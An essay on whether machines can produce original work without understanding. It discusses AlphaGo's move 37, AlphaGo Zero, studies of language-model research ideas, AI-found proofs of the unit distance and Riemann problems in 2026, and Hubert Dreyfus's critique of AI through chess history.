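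The policy network estimated how likely a strong human player was to make each legal move. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server, and it learned to predict the next move correctly 57% of the time. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. The team trained it on games that an improved version of the policy network had played against itself.

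The search then simulated thousands of ways the game might continue. At each position in a simulation, it followed the move with the highest priority:

priority = average result so far + c × P ÷ (1 + N)

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and c is the same for every move in that position. When the program reached a position it had not yet evaluated, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game played to the end. It then used that average to update its estimates of the moves that had led there. When the search ended, the program played the move it had tried most often.

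This formula lets the search find moves that people would hardly ever make. Suppose P is 0.3 for a familiar move and 0.0001 for an odd one (these numbers are invented). The odd move's bonus starts out 3,000 times smaller. But after 2,999 visits to the familiar move, the familiar move's bonus has shrunk to 0.3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.0001 (times c), the same as the untried odd move's. If their average results are also equal, the search now tries the odd move, and it keeps going back to that move if it leads to good positions.

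Something like this happened at move 37 of the second game. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge, where players traditionally thought it would give away too much territory. Some commentators thought at first that it was a mistake. Silver later looked up the policy network's estimate of the chance that a human would play the move, which was about 1 in 10,000.

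That figure is a network's estimate, based largely on the play of strong amateurs. With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were empty and most would have been terrible places to play, so a low probability is not remarkable in itself. The move is remarkable because it was both very unlikely and, as far as the experts could tell, very good. AlphaGo won the game, and according to Delacroix the move led Go experts to reconsider widely shared strategic assumptions.

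Franceschelli and Musolesi argued in 2023 that language models produce little novelty by design, because their training makes them continue a text in the most likely way. AlphaGo's policy network fits that description and, on its own, would almost never have played move 37. AlphaGo departed from human practice because its value network and search were aimed at winning, which doesn't require playing like a human. Language models trained on checked results are similarly free to depart from human practice.

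Delacroix denies that AlphaGo originated anything. She argues that the rules allow Move 37 and experts already know the rules, so the program only made available what people were already acquainted with. This seems to be the assumption that Turing criticized. The experts knew that the move was legal, but not that it was good. Her standard would also mean that no human player has ever originated a move, since the rules allow those moves too.

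Her stronger argument is that AlphaGo did not try to challenge anyone's expectations. The policy network contained a fair record of what players expect, but the search used it only to decide where to look first. Only the experts saw that the move overturned a convention. This is a real difference from a human innovator, but it concerns how the program arrived at the move and doesn't affect how good the move was.

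### Learning without human games

AlphaGo had learned from human games, so a sceptic could still say that it had rearranged what people taught it. In 2017 Silver and colleagues answered this in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. Their new program, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules and random play. A single network estimated both which moves were good and which player was likely to win. The program played against itself, choosing each move with a search of 1,600 simulations. Because the search looked ahead, its choices were usually better than the network's first guesses. Training adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict the winner, which improved later searches.

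AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It rediscovered corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and it came to prefer some variations that were new to them. It predicted professional players' moves less accurately than a similar network trained on human games, but it played better.

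For Go, the limit on output has been refuted. People supplied the rules, the learning procedure and the search, but nobody supplied the strategy or knew it. Lovelace's neglected clause was about mathematics, and if we read it as a limit on machines in general, the machine proofs of 2026 refute it too. Samuel's forecast has also failed, because the team that built AlphaGo Zero did not need to understand Go better than the program would.

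This implies less about understanding. AlphaGo Zero reliably distinguishes good positions from bad ones, and its network may contain some internal model of the game, but few people would say that it consciously understands anything. If it doesn't, original play in Go doesn't require conscious understanding. However, the claim that novelty requires understanding is about open-ended novelty, and Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner.

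### Machine ideas for research

Research has neither, which makes it a harder test. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had 49 researchers in language technology and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write proposals on the same assigned topics. A language model evened out the writing style, and 79 experts then scored the proposals without knowing where each came from. On a ten-point scale, the machine's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84, a difference too large to put down to chance. The machine's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that gap could have been chance.

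The comparison somewhat favors the machine, because most of the researchers thought up their idea for the study and, on average, placed it only a little above the middle of their own past ideas. Also, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct. Turing had compared minds to atomic piles. He wrote that in most people an idea from outside sets off, on average, less than one new idea and the reaction dies away, while in a few it sets off a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be like those few, and the duplicates suggest that this one was not.

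Si, Hashimoto and Yang then tested the ideas in practice and reported the results in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They assigned ideas at random to 43 researchers, each of whom spent more than 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing whether each idea came from a person or the machine. Scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The machine's lead disappeared, and the human ideas now scored higher on many measures, although a small lead is weak evidence with only 43 projects.

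So the experts who read the proposals had overrated the machine's ideas. Unscripted novelty has to be appropriate as well as new, and a research idea is appropriate partly if it works when somebody tries it. But the follow-up does not support the limit on output, since it found the machine's ideas roughly as good as the experts'. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so we can infer little about current models from its weaknesses.

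### Who originated move 37?

No performance could refute the claim about the source, however, because in this form the objection has become a view about who deserves credit. Whatever move AlphaGo played, Samuel could still have said that it came from the programmers.

If Lovelace's objection is about who deserves credit, it would also credit Lee Sedol's teachers with his moves. In the fourth game, Lee won with move 78, which AlphaGo had given about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, the same as move 37. Lee had studied Go under teachers since childhood, but we don't say they originated move 78, because they had no idea of it. DeepMind's engineers likewise had no idea of move 37, so they deserve credit for building a program that finds such moves, but not for finding that one.

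A defender of Samuel can reply that Lee had purposes of his own. He chose a life in Go, and in 2019 he gave up professional play, partly because programs had become unbeatable. AlphaGo could not have taken up another game or quit Go. Franceschelli and Musolesi likewise considered intention and self-awareness the hard problem of machine creativity. They thought other shortcomings, such as a program's failure to check its own drafts, were easier to fix, and developers have since made progress on those.

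The difference in purposes is real and supports a narrower version of Samuel's claim. People chose AlphaGo's goal, and the program found the means. Wiener worried about this same situation, in which the builders are responsible for the goal but cannot foresee how the machine will pursue it.

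## Machine proofs of open mathematical problems in 2026

Lovelace's neglected clause, that the Engine could not anticipate analytical truths, was about mathematics, which is a harder test than Go. A program looking for a move like move 37 chooses from a few hundred points, but a proof can draw on any branch of mathematics and on concepts its author invents for it. Mathematics is also a clearer test than most research, because people can check whether a proof is valid without agreeing on how interesting it is.

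### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the answer that he and most experts had believed. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a simplified version of the model's proof and reflections on it by nine mathematicians.

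If *n* points are in a row, one unit apart, then *n* − 1 pairs are at unit distance. A large square grid gives nearly 2*n* such pairs, since almost every point has a neighbour to its right and another above it. Erdős did better by choosing a different distance as the unit. In a grid of whole-number points, each point has others at distance 5 in 12 directions, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². If we shrink the grid until that distance becomes 1, we get nearly 6*n* pairs. Using the distance √1105 instead gives 32 directions and nearly 16*n* pairs.

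In larger grids, a single distance can occur in more directions, but the number of directions grows very slowly. Erdős's construction gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a positive constant, so the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, which means the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero. If he was right, the maximum eventually falls below n^1.01, n^1.0001, and *n* raised to any other fixed exponent above 1.

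The model disproved his conjecture. It showed that, for some fixed ε greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. The nine mathematicians work out a value for ε of about 6 × 10^-38, which is so small that n^ε doesn't reach 2 until *n* has about 5 × 10^36 digits. But the conjecture is about what happens as *n* grows without limit, so any fixed ε greater than zero refutes it.

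### How the counterexample works

Mathematicians can treat the grid point (a, b) as a single number, a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. When we multiply two such numbers, their distances from zero multiply as well. Some primes split into a pair of mirror-image factors:

- 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)
- 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)
- 17 = (4 + i)(4 − i)

If we pick one factor from each pair and multiply them, we get 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different numbers, all at distance √1105 from zero. Rotating these 8 by quarter turns gives the 32 directions. Each additional prime doubles the number of directions, but Erdős had to use larger and larger primes, which need larger grids, so the doublings come too slowly to add a fixed amount to the exponent.

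The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. A number field is a collection of numbers in which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify a member. The numbers a + bi, where a and b are fractions, form a field of degree 2. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a prime such as 101 splits into f mirror-image pairs of factors instead of one pair. There are then 2^f ways to pick one factor from each pair, and more if factors can repeat. Roughly speaking, multiplying the chosen factors and dividing the product by its mirror image gives a step of length exactly 1, as (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5 does in the ordinary grid.

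The points themselves come from a regular lattice in a space of 2f dimensions. The proof takes all the lattice points inside a box of fixed width and projects them onto a plane. In the kind of field the proof uses, a step that has length 1 in this plane is equally short in all the other directions, so a step from a point well inside the box ends inside the box. The number of points then grows like A^f and the number of unit steps from each point like B^f, where A and B are fixed numbers greater than 1. Since

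B^f = (A^f)^(log B / log A)

the number of steps per point is a fixed power of the number of points, and that power is ε.

Some combinations of factors, however, don't correspond to any number in the field, and the lattice usually gets sparser as the degree rises. These losses would outweigh the gain if they grew faster than exponentially. But in the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of fields in which the losses grow no faster than that, and the model used one of these towers.

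### Known and new ingredients

The companion paper traces most of the parts to earlier work.

| Ingredient | Where it came from |
| --- | --- |
| Reading the grid as numbers a + bi | Erdős's own construction |
| Getting many numbers out of combinations of prime factors by a counting argument | Similar to an argument by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, who needed only one number |
| Endless towers of fields with controlled losses | Golod and Shafarevich |
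| Towers in which chosen primes split completely | Known; Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had a stronger version |
| Towers as a source of error-correcting codes and sphere packings | Lenstra, then Litsyn and Tsfasman |
| Raising the degree without limit, with fixed primes and a box of fixed width, to place points in the plane | New |

Experts had good reasons not to take the new step, even though it looks small in the table. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains that the natural generalization of Erdős's grid uses a larger grid in some other fixed field, and that it gives the same bound whichever field you choose. So nothing suggests that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree. He had also considered letting the degree grow, but found the idea "very scary" because it is hard to keep one's intuition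 while so many quantities change at once. The model's written reasoning includes the possibility that an enormous degree is "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if asked to look for one, but that nobody had a reason to ask. She also warns that one published success leaves out all the times AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof. Arul Shankar is more impressed, and concludes that current models can have original, ingenious ideas. These views are compatible. On Boden's scale, the proof is a new combination of known parts, or a search far out in a known space, and it does not change the rules of the subject. Most good human mathematics is of this kind too.

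People then improved the proof. The model had used several primes where Sawin saw that one is enough.

### Gowers on hints

When Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, heard about the result on a video call, he thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting his world view, and was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky. He does not say that this happened.

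He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints that an expert would need to find it. Imagine a book that translates strings of bits into hints, with short strings for common advice. The difficulty of a proof is the length of the shortest string that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert can always do without a hint of k bits by trying all 2^k possibilities, so Gowers adjusts the measure to something like

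2^k + t

where t is the time it takes to finish the proof once you have the hint. A ten-bit hint saves about a thousand attempts, and a forty-bit hint about a trillion.

A hint carries more information when it is more surprising. "Look for a counterexample" gives one bit to someone who thinks the conjecture is as likely to be false as true. An expert who gives it a 1 in 50 chance of being false (an invented figure) learns log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Gowers had thought a little about the problem and never considered trying to disprove it.

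Gowers's first two hints for the unit distance problem would be to look for a counterexample and to generalize Erdős's grid. Sawin supplied a third, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the prime factors bounded in size, but doubted that even this would turn the rest into an exercise. Still, Gowers thinks the list is fairly short. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related problem, on the number of different distances among *n* points, would have needed a much longer list, because several of its ideas had no obvious connection to the question.

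The measure also helps with the evidence claim. A system without understanding is more likely to stumble on a proof that needs few hints, so finding such a proof is weaker evidence of understanding. But the length of the list depends on who the experts are. The list is short for someone who already knows about towers of number fields, but few people who work on points in the plane do.

Gowers did not expect this explanation to work for long. He bet that AI systems would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss in hindsight as easier than expected.

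### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, came six months later. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns the irregular way prime numbers thin out. A smooth formula estimates how many primes there are below x, and the hypothesis implies that its error is never much larger than √x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula overshoots by about 38,000, while √x is a million. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. He proposed that all the points where this function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line.

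On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines it in three steps:

1. An argument from arithmetic puts an upper limit on certain sums over the primes, across long stretches of the number line.
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line, these sums would at some point exceed the limit. So it has none there.
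3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left either.

Mathematicians understand the second and third steps well. The difficult first step uses a chain of about √x theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Alpöge chose the general approach, by analogy with a simpler setting, and Claude suggested the length of the chain. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In Gowers's terms, an expert gave the machine some of the hints, and we don't know how many bits they were worth. The unit distance proof is therefore clearer evidence of what a model can do alone, although the Riemann hypothesis is a much bigger result.

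Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that makes every step explicit enough for a program to check. He did not write a paper explaining the argument. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day because the code states the hypothesis correctly, it compiles, the theorem it proves is the one stated, and several independently written checkers accept the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors.

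Nobody had to follow the argument to do any of this. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Some of the obscurity was avoidable. Alpöge first said the written-out proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. He also expected most of it to be unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original 17 million. The original's length is therefore little evidence of how deep the argument is.

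In early December there was still no complete explanation for human readers. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide makes the crucial inequality depend on thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves out the hard arithmetic estimate.

Anthropic had reported an earlier attempt in August, in which Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but found a related result. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. People had chosen the goal, as they did for AlphaGo, but had not asked for this result.

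### Machine proofs that people can read

Machine proofs can be readable. In October 2026 an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which the zeros of the zeta function stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Human experts worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

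The unit distance proof is readable too. In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, the whole argument takes only a few pages for a reader who has taken a graduate course in algebraic number theory. Victor Wang, another of the nine, says this made it fairly easy to check.

An expert can follow the few pages of the unit distance proof by OpenAI's model, but nobody can follow the 17 million lines of Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same way. That difference concerns human understanding, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's model understood its proof or that Claude didn't understand its own.

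### A test with unpublished problems

All of these results are successes that companies chose to announce. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao complains that such announcements usually leave out the number of attempts, the cost and the amount of human help. He points to the First Proof project as a better source of evidence.

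Each batch of First Proof contains ten research problems from working mathematicians in different fields. The contributors have solved their problems but have never posted the solutions online, so a model can't have memorized them. For the second batch, the organizers ran four AI systems under controlled conditions, using models publicly available on 28 May 2026. Expert referees graded the answers for correctness and writing quality. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The computing cost was tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

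Seven out of ten is the combined score of four systems, so a single system may have done worse. Somebody had also recently solved each of the problems, which makes them easier on average than famous conjectures. But First Proof is better evidence against the objection from memorization than the famous results are. It also covers many fields, so its results are harder to attribute to one lucky search.

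### Understanding as the aim

Tao asks his readers to suppose that AI will soon be able to handle a reasonable share of research mathematics, and then asks what mathematicians want from a proof. He answers with five stages: find the proof, verify it, explain it clearly, have the community digest and accept it, and work it into the standard theory of the field. In the past, progress on one stage usually brought progress on the others. Someone who struggled for years with a hard problem would also develop techniques, train students and write explanations. Mathematicians could therefore reward people for solving problems and get the other stages as well.

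Tao thinks AI may break this link. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If companies compete to solve famous problems, they may produce proofs faster than anyone can understand them. In August, three months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, he warned that we might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understands well enough to explain.

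He also warns against proofs that read too smoothly. A human author tends to leave traces of difficulty, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so the reader knows where to slow down. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a similar case in an open letter in September, calling solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for reaching conceptual understanding.

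Some evidence supports Tao's worry about explanation. Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, compared public AI accounts of 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. Statistical models trained on other texts scored each document on six features. Ding matched each AI text with up to five human texts of similar length and gave every problem equal weight. The table shows the differences in standard deviations of the human papers on the same problem. A positive number means the AI accounts scored higher.

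| Feature | AI minus human | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims to resolve the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connections between fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| Assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Questions for later research | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explanation of methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

The AI accounts emphasized the result and included less about how to reuse the method or where it stops working. But Ding measured the wording of texts, not the thinking behind them, and most of the AI accounts came from a few groups that had reasons to stress that a problem was solved. A model might explain its methods well if asked.

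In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in order, citing only definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The researchers compared each proof's citations with those in a standard English edition of Euclid. They measured similarity as the number of citations two proofs share divided by the number of distinct citations across both. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, the similarity is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

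The three Opus runs had an average similarity of 0.68 with each other but only 0.37 with Euclid. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in Euclid. Li and colleagues conclude that the models tend to work from first principles instead of relying on later, more established results.

That conclusion may be too strong. Three runs of one model can be expected to resemble each other, although the pattern also held overall across the different models. More importantly, the researchers told the models to list everything they used, while Euclid often leaves an obvious axiom unstated. By the researchers' own classification, about 68% of the Opus proofs followed the same logical path as Euclid's and differed only in how detailed their citations were. Much of the difference in "style" may therefore come from how thoroughly the proofs list what they use. And if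 the models do argue from first principles more often than people do, that hardly suggests they understand less.

### Is a proof that nobody understands a proof?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further than Tao. They argue that a proof is special because it gives you a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since you can in principle go through the proof yourself. This requires the proof to be intelligible and shareable. On this view, a derivation that no human can grasp is not a proof in the full sense, even if it contains no mistakes.

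Philosophers had a similar argument after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem with the help of a computer that checked far more cases than a person could. One reply is that anyone can check the Riemann proof too, by running the checkers, and Rubinstein published his scripts for that purpose. This requires trusting the checking programs, but not taking Alpöge's word for anything. De Toffoli and Duede could rightly say that you then know the theorem is true without seeing why. But mathematicians are often in this position with human work as well, since they regularly rely on results from outside their own fields, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge.

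A readable proof isn't guaranteed to be correct either. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Alessandro Maria Masullo of Stanford circulated his own, which a colleague said he had developed without AI. IANS (2026) reported that mathematicians, some using AI models, had found problems in the draft that would have to be resolved before anyone could accept it. The unreadable proof is better evidence that the hypothesis is true, though a readable one is better for nearly everything else mathematicians want.

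The disagreement is partly about what "proof" means. Alpöge and Claude have a correct derivation, which is enough on one definition. If people must also be able to understand it, they have only part of a proof, and the same code will become one when somebody explains it. It is reasonable to care about understanding, but the result matters even without it, because mathematicians can now rely on the hypothesis in other work, and those who try to explain it know that there is something to explain.

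### The machine's understanding and ours

Neither Tao nor De Toffoli and Duede defend the necessity claim. Tao assumes for the sake of argument that the machines will succeed, so his case doesn't depend on their failing at anything. De Toffoli and Duede come closer, writing that for most of history, proving a new theorem required a grasp of the ideas that make it true. As a general law, this would be the necessity claim applied to mathematics, but they offer it as history and don't predict that machines will stop finding correct derivations. They defend a standard for what should count as a proof.

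With that change, the argument becomes one about human understanding, so it can't be used to determine whether the machine understood. On De Toffoli and Duede's view, a machine that fully understood its derivation but could not explain it to us would not have given us a proof. A page that people find illuminating could satisfy them even if the machine that printed it understood nothing. The unit distance proof already meets their standard, since experts could read and simplify it, and Thomas Bloom, one of the nine, thinks it taught them something about the problem.

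The old argument is weak as a prediction that machines without understanding must fail on truly new problems, because that failure did not occur. Anyone who still accepts that unscripted novelty requires understanding has to conclude that these models understand, in at least one of the three senses.

They plainly have the first, reliable use of concepts, over a wide range of mathematics. There is some evidence for the second, an internal model of what the words are about. The unit distance model's written reasoning went quickly through many ideas and then, as Shankar describes it, became methodical once it reached the right one. We would expect this from a system that can tell a promising structure from a hopeless one. But a model's written reasoning may not accurately record the computation that produced the answer, and Tao points out that the inner workings of proprietary models are a corporate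 secret. To test for an internal model, researchers would have to find the relevant structures inside the network and alter them, as they did with Othello-GPT. None of the proofs bears on the third sense, conscious grasp, because a proof's validity does not depend on whether there was anything it was like to find it.

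## Dreyfus on expertise, tested by chess programs and robots

Mathematicians can break a proof into explicit steps, which is why a program could check 17 million lines that nobody had read. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at MIT and later at Berkeley, argued that most human skill can't be broken down this way. In his view, a chess master or a driver sees what to do, and no list of rules captures what they see. If he was right, programs built from rules would do well at puzzles and badly at most of what people do every day.

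Dreyfus spent the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, assessing work on thinking machines. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he compared the researchers to alchemists, who extracted quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The chess program he wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw played poorly, and in 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Dreyfus found the same early success and later disappointment in machine translation and problem solving.

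### Zeroing in and counting out

Dreyfus's main evidence was a transcript, quoted by Simon, of a chess player thinking aloud. The player began, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and then worked through a line of moves that would win the piece, a rook. Dreyfus called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working through the moves "counting out". Chess programs counted out, and Dreyfus asked how the player had found the rook at all. Simon's own team estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, too few to find the rook by checking everything.

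Dreyfus rejected the suggestion that the player counts out unconsciously and very fast. If the unconscious counting is quick and accurate, he argued, it is odd that the player stops at the rook and continues slowly and consciously. If it is inaccurate, the player gains little by repeating it more slowly. This argument doesn't rule out a rough unconscious pass followed by a careful conscious one. But Dreyfus was right that the two jobs differ, and AlphaGo's designers later divided them similarly between its policy network and its search.

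Dreyfus found a similar gap in a program that Simon's team wrote to plan proofs in logic. The team sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight "essential" ones, which change an expression a lot, and four "inessential" ones. The program then planned with only the essential ones. He pointed out that the sorting was the insightful part, and that people had done it before the program started.

He also thought that players tolerate an ambiguity that programs cannot. Whether a chess piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and what a capture would expose, and some of these depend in turn on which other pieces are in danger. A programmer who tried to define "danger" completely would go round in a circle. A player makes the idea only as precise as the next move requires. (Away from the board, where almost any fact might matter, the difficulty becomes a version of what philosophers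 call the frame problem.)

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) expanded the argument into an attack on a tradition, going back to Plato, that holds that all real knowledge can be stated as rules. In *Hubert Dreyfus*, Brey (2001) separates two of the assumptions that Dreyfus rejected. One is that people think by applying rules to symbols. The other is that rules can reproduce what people know, whether or not people use those rules. A chess program that wins by methods no person uses is evidence against Dreyfus on the second assumption but has no bearing on the first.

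### From novice to expert

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, later studied for the US Air Force how people acquire skills. The version they published in 1986 has five stages:

1. A novice follows rules that need no judgment, such as changing gear at a certain speed or counting the value of the pieces in an exchange.
2. An advanced beginner has met enough cases to notice things that are hard to define, such as the sound of a straining engine.
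3. A competent performer has too many such things to attend to, so picks a plan and feels responsible for how it turns out.
4. A proficient performer sees at once what matters but still has to work out what to do about it.
5. An expert sees what to do as well.

On this account, experts stop using the novice's rules instead of running them faster, except perhaps when something unfamiliar happens. Dreyfus and Dreyfus described everyday know-how as "knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases" in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988).

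The brothers tested the idea on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. He played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second, and he more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The test involved only one player, but it suggests that strong chess does not need much slow, conscious calculation. It can't rule out that Kaplan used unconscious rules, because neither he nor the brothers could observe what his brain was doing.

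The stages also implied a limit on expert systems, programs that engineers built by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules. According to Brey, Dreyfus concluded that such systems could become competent, at about the level of an advanced student, but could not reach expertise in fields like medicine. On the stage model, the specialists no longer relied on the rules they gave the engineers.

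### What Dreyfus predicted about chess

Dreyfus reported that one chess program had lost a game in 1960, and journalists turned this into a prediction about all chess programs. In 1997, *Newsweek* reported that he thought no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) traces that story to his account of the 1960 game. Many people remember Dreyfus as the man who said computers would never play good chess, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett repeated the claim to the BBC in 2017.

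Dreyfus also made his earlier position sound more consistent than it was. The day after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, he said on television that he had always accepted that computers could, in principle, play at that level. He had written in 1965 that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit. But he had also listed chess and Go as "uncomputable games" and said there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. He then conceded that for chess this was only a practical objection.

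Martin and Williams reconstruct the practical objection as an argument by elimination. To play chess unbeatably, a machine would have to use one of three methods:

- It could trace every possible line of play. The engineer Claude Shannon put the number of possible games at 10^120 or more, and estimated that a machine checking one position every microsecond would need 10^90 years.
- It could use a mathematical shortcut that makes the tracing unnecessary. Nobody had found one for chess.
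- It could use rules of thumb to discard most moves and then count out the rest. Dreyfus thought this would fail because masters' skill does not consist of rules that a programmer could extract.

In the game of nim, a player can use a shortcut instead of looking ahead. Players take turns removing any number of matches from one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. Suppose the rows hold 3, 4 and 5 matches, which in binary are 011, 100 and 101. You win by always leaving an even number of 1s in every column. Here the middle column has a single 1, so you take two matches from the row of three, which leaves 001, 100 and 101. Whatever your opponent does will make some column odd, and you can then make them all even again. A 1951 computer called Nimrod played this way.

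The argument has two weaknesses. Its list of methods omits an important one, using experts' recorded moves without asking the experts for their rules. Its conclusion is also about unbeatable play, but a program can become world champion by playing slightly better than the current champion.

In 1967 Dreyfus played MacHack VI, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, Greenblatt had given it fifty rules of thumb from his own knowledge of the game. The game record in *Mac Hack VI (Computer)* shows that Dreyfus lost in 37 moves. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT who arranged the match, wrote that the machine "very roundly trounced" him. Simon, quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki, called the game "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers".

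Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, so his defeat was no test of what he had said about experts. It did show how quickly his report on the state of the art had aged, since he had written in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess. MacHack was itself an amateur. It drew one game and lost four in its first tournament, according to Wall's *MacHack Attack* (2008), and the museum gives its later rating as 1400, the level of a good high-school player. (Greenblatt, whom ChessBase quotes, remembered 1523.)

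In 1972 Dreyfus wrote that MacHack seemed to have reached "a point of saturation", as one would expect given the limitations of digital computers. This prediction about performance turned out to be wrong. Martin and Williams show that he did not claim machines would never play good chess, but he did expect the programs of his day to stop improving.

### Papert's reply

Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused him of taking the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. Dreyfus had put checkers among the games a computer can manage and chess among those it cannot. Papert answered that the difference is one of quantity. If a player has about 7 legal moves in a typical checkers position and 30 in a chess position, then looking six moves ahead means examining

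7^6 = 117,649 sequences in checkers

30^6 = 729,000,000 sequences in chess

A computer about 6,000 times as fast would make up the difference. Papert complained that Dreyfus never asked what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

He also objected to the use of introspection. A clear blue sky looks smooth to us, although the retina is a mosaic of separate cells. Similarly, the feeling of seeing a good move all at once is little evidence of how the brain found it, and no evidence of how a machine must find one.

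Papert was right about chess and introspection, but outside games, results over the next two decades favored Dreyfus. Papert and his colleague Marvin Minsky led work on microworlds, small artificial domains such as a table of toy blocks, which they hoped to make more realistic and combine. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, nobody found a way to extend them to everyday common sense. In 1984 another group began the Cyc project to write down common sense as more than a million assertions, including that unsupported objects fall and that people normally wear underwear. Brey reported in 2001 that nobody expected it to solve machine translation any longer. Hand-written rules thus failed to capture everyday knowledge, as Dreyfus had predicted, and apparently for the reason he gave.

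### From Deep Blue to chess without search

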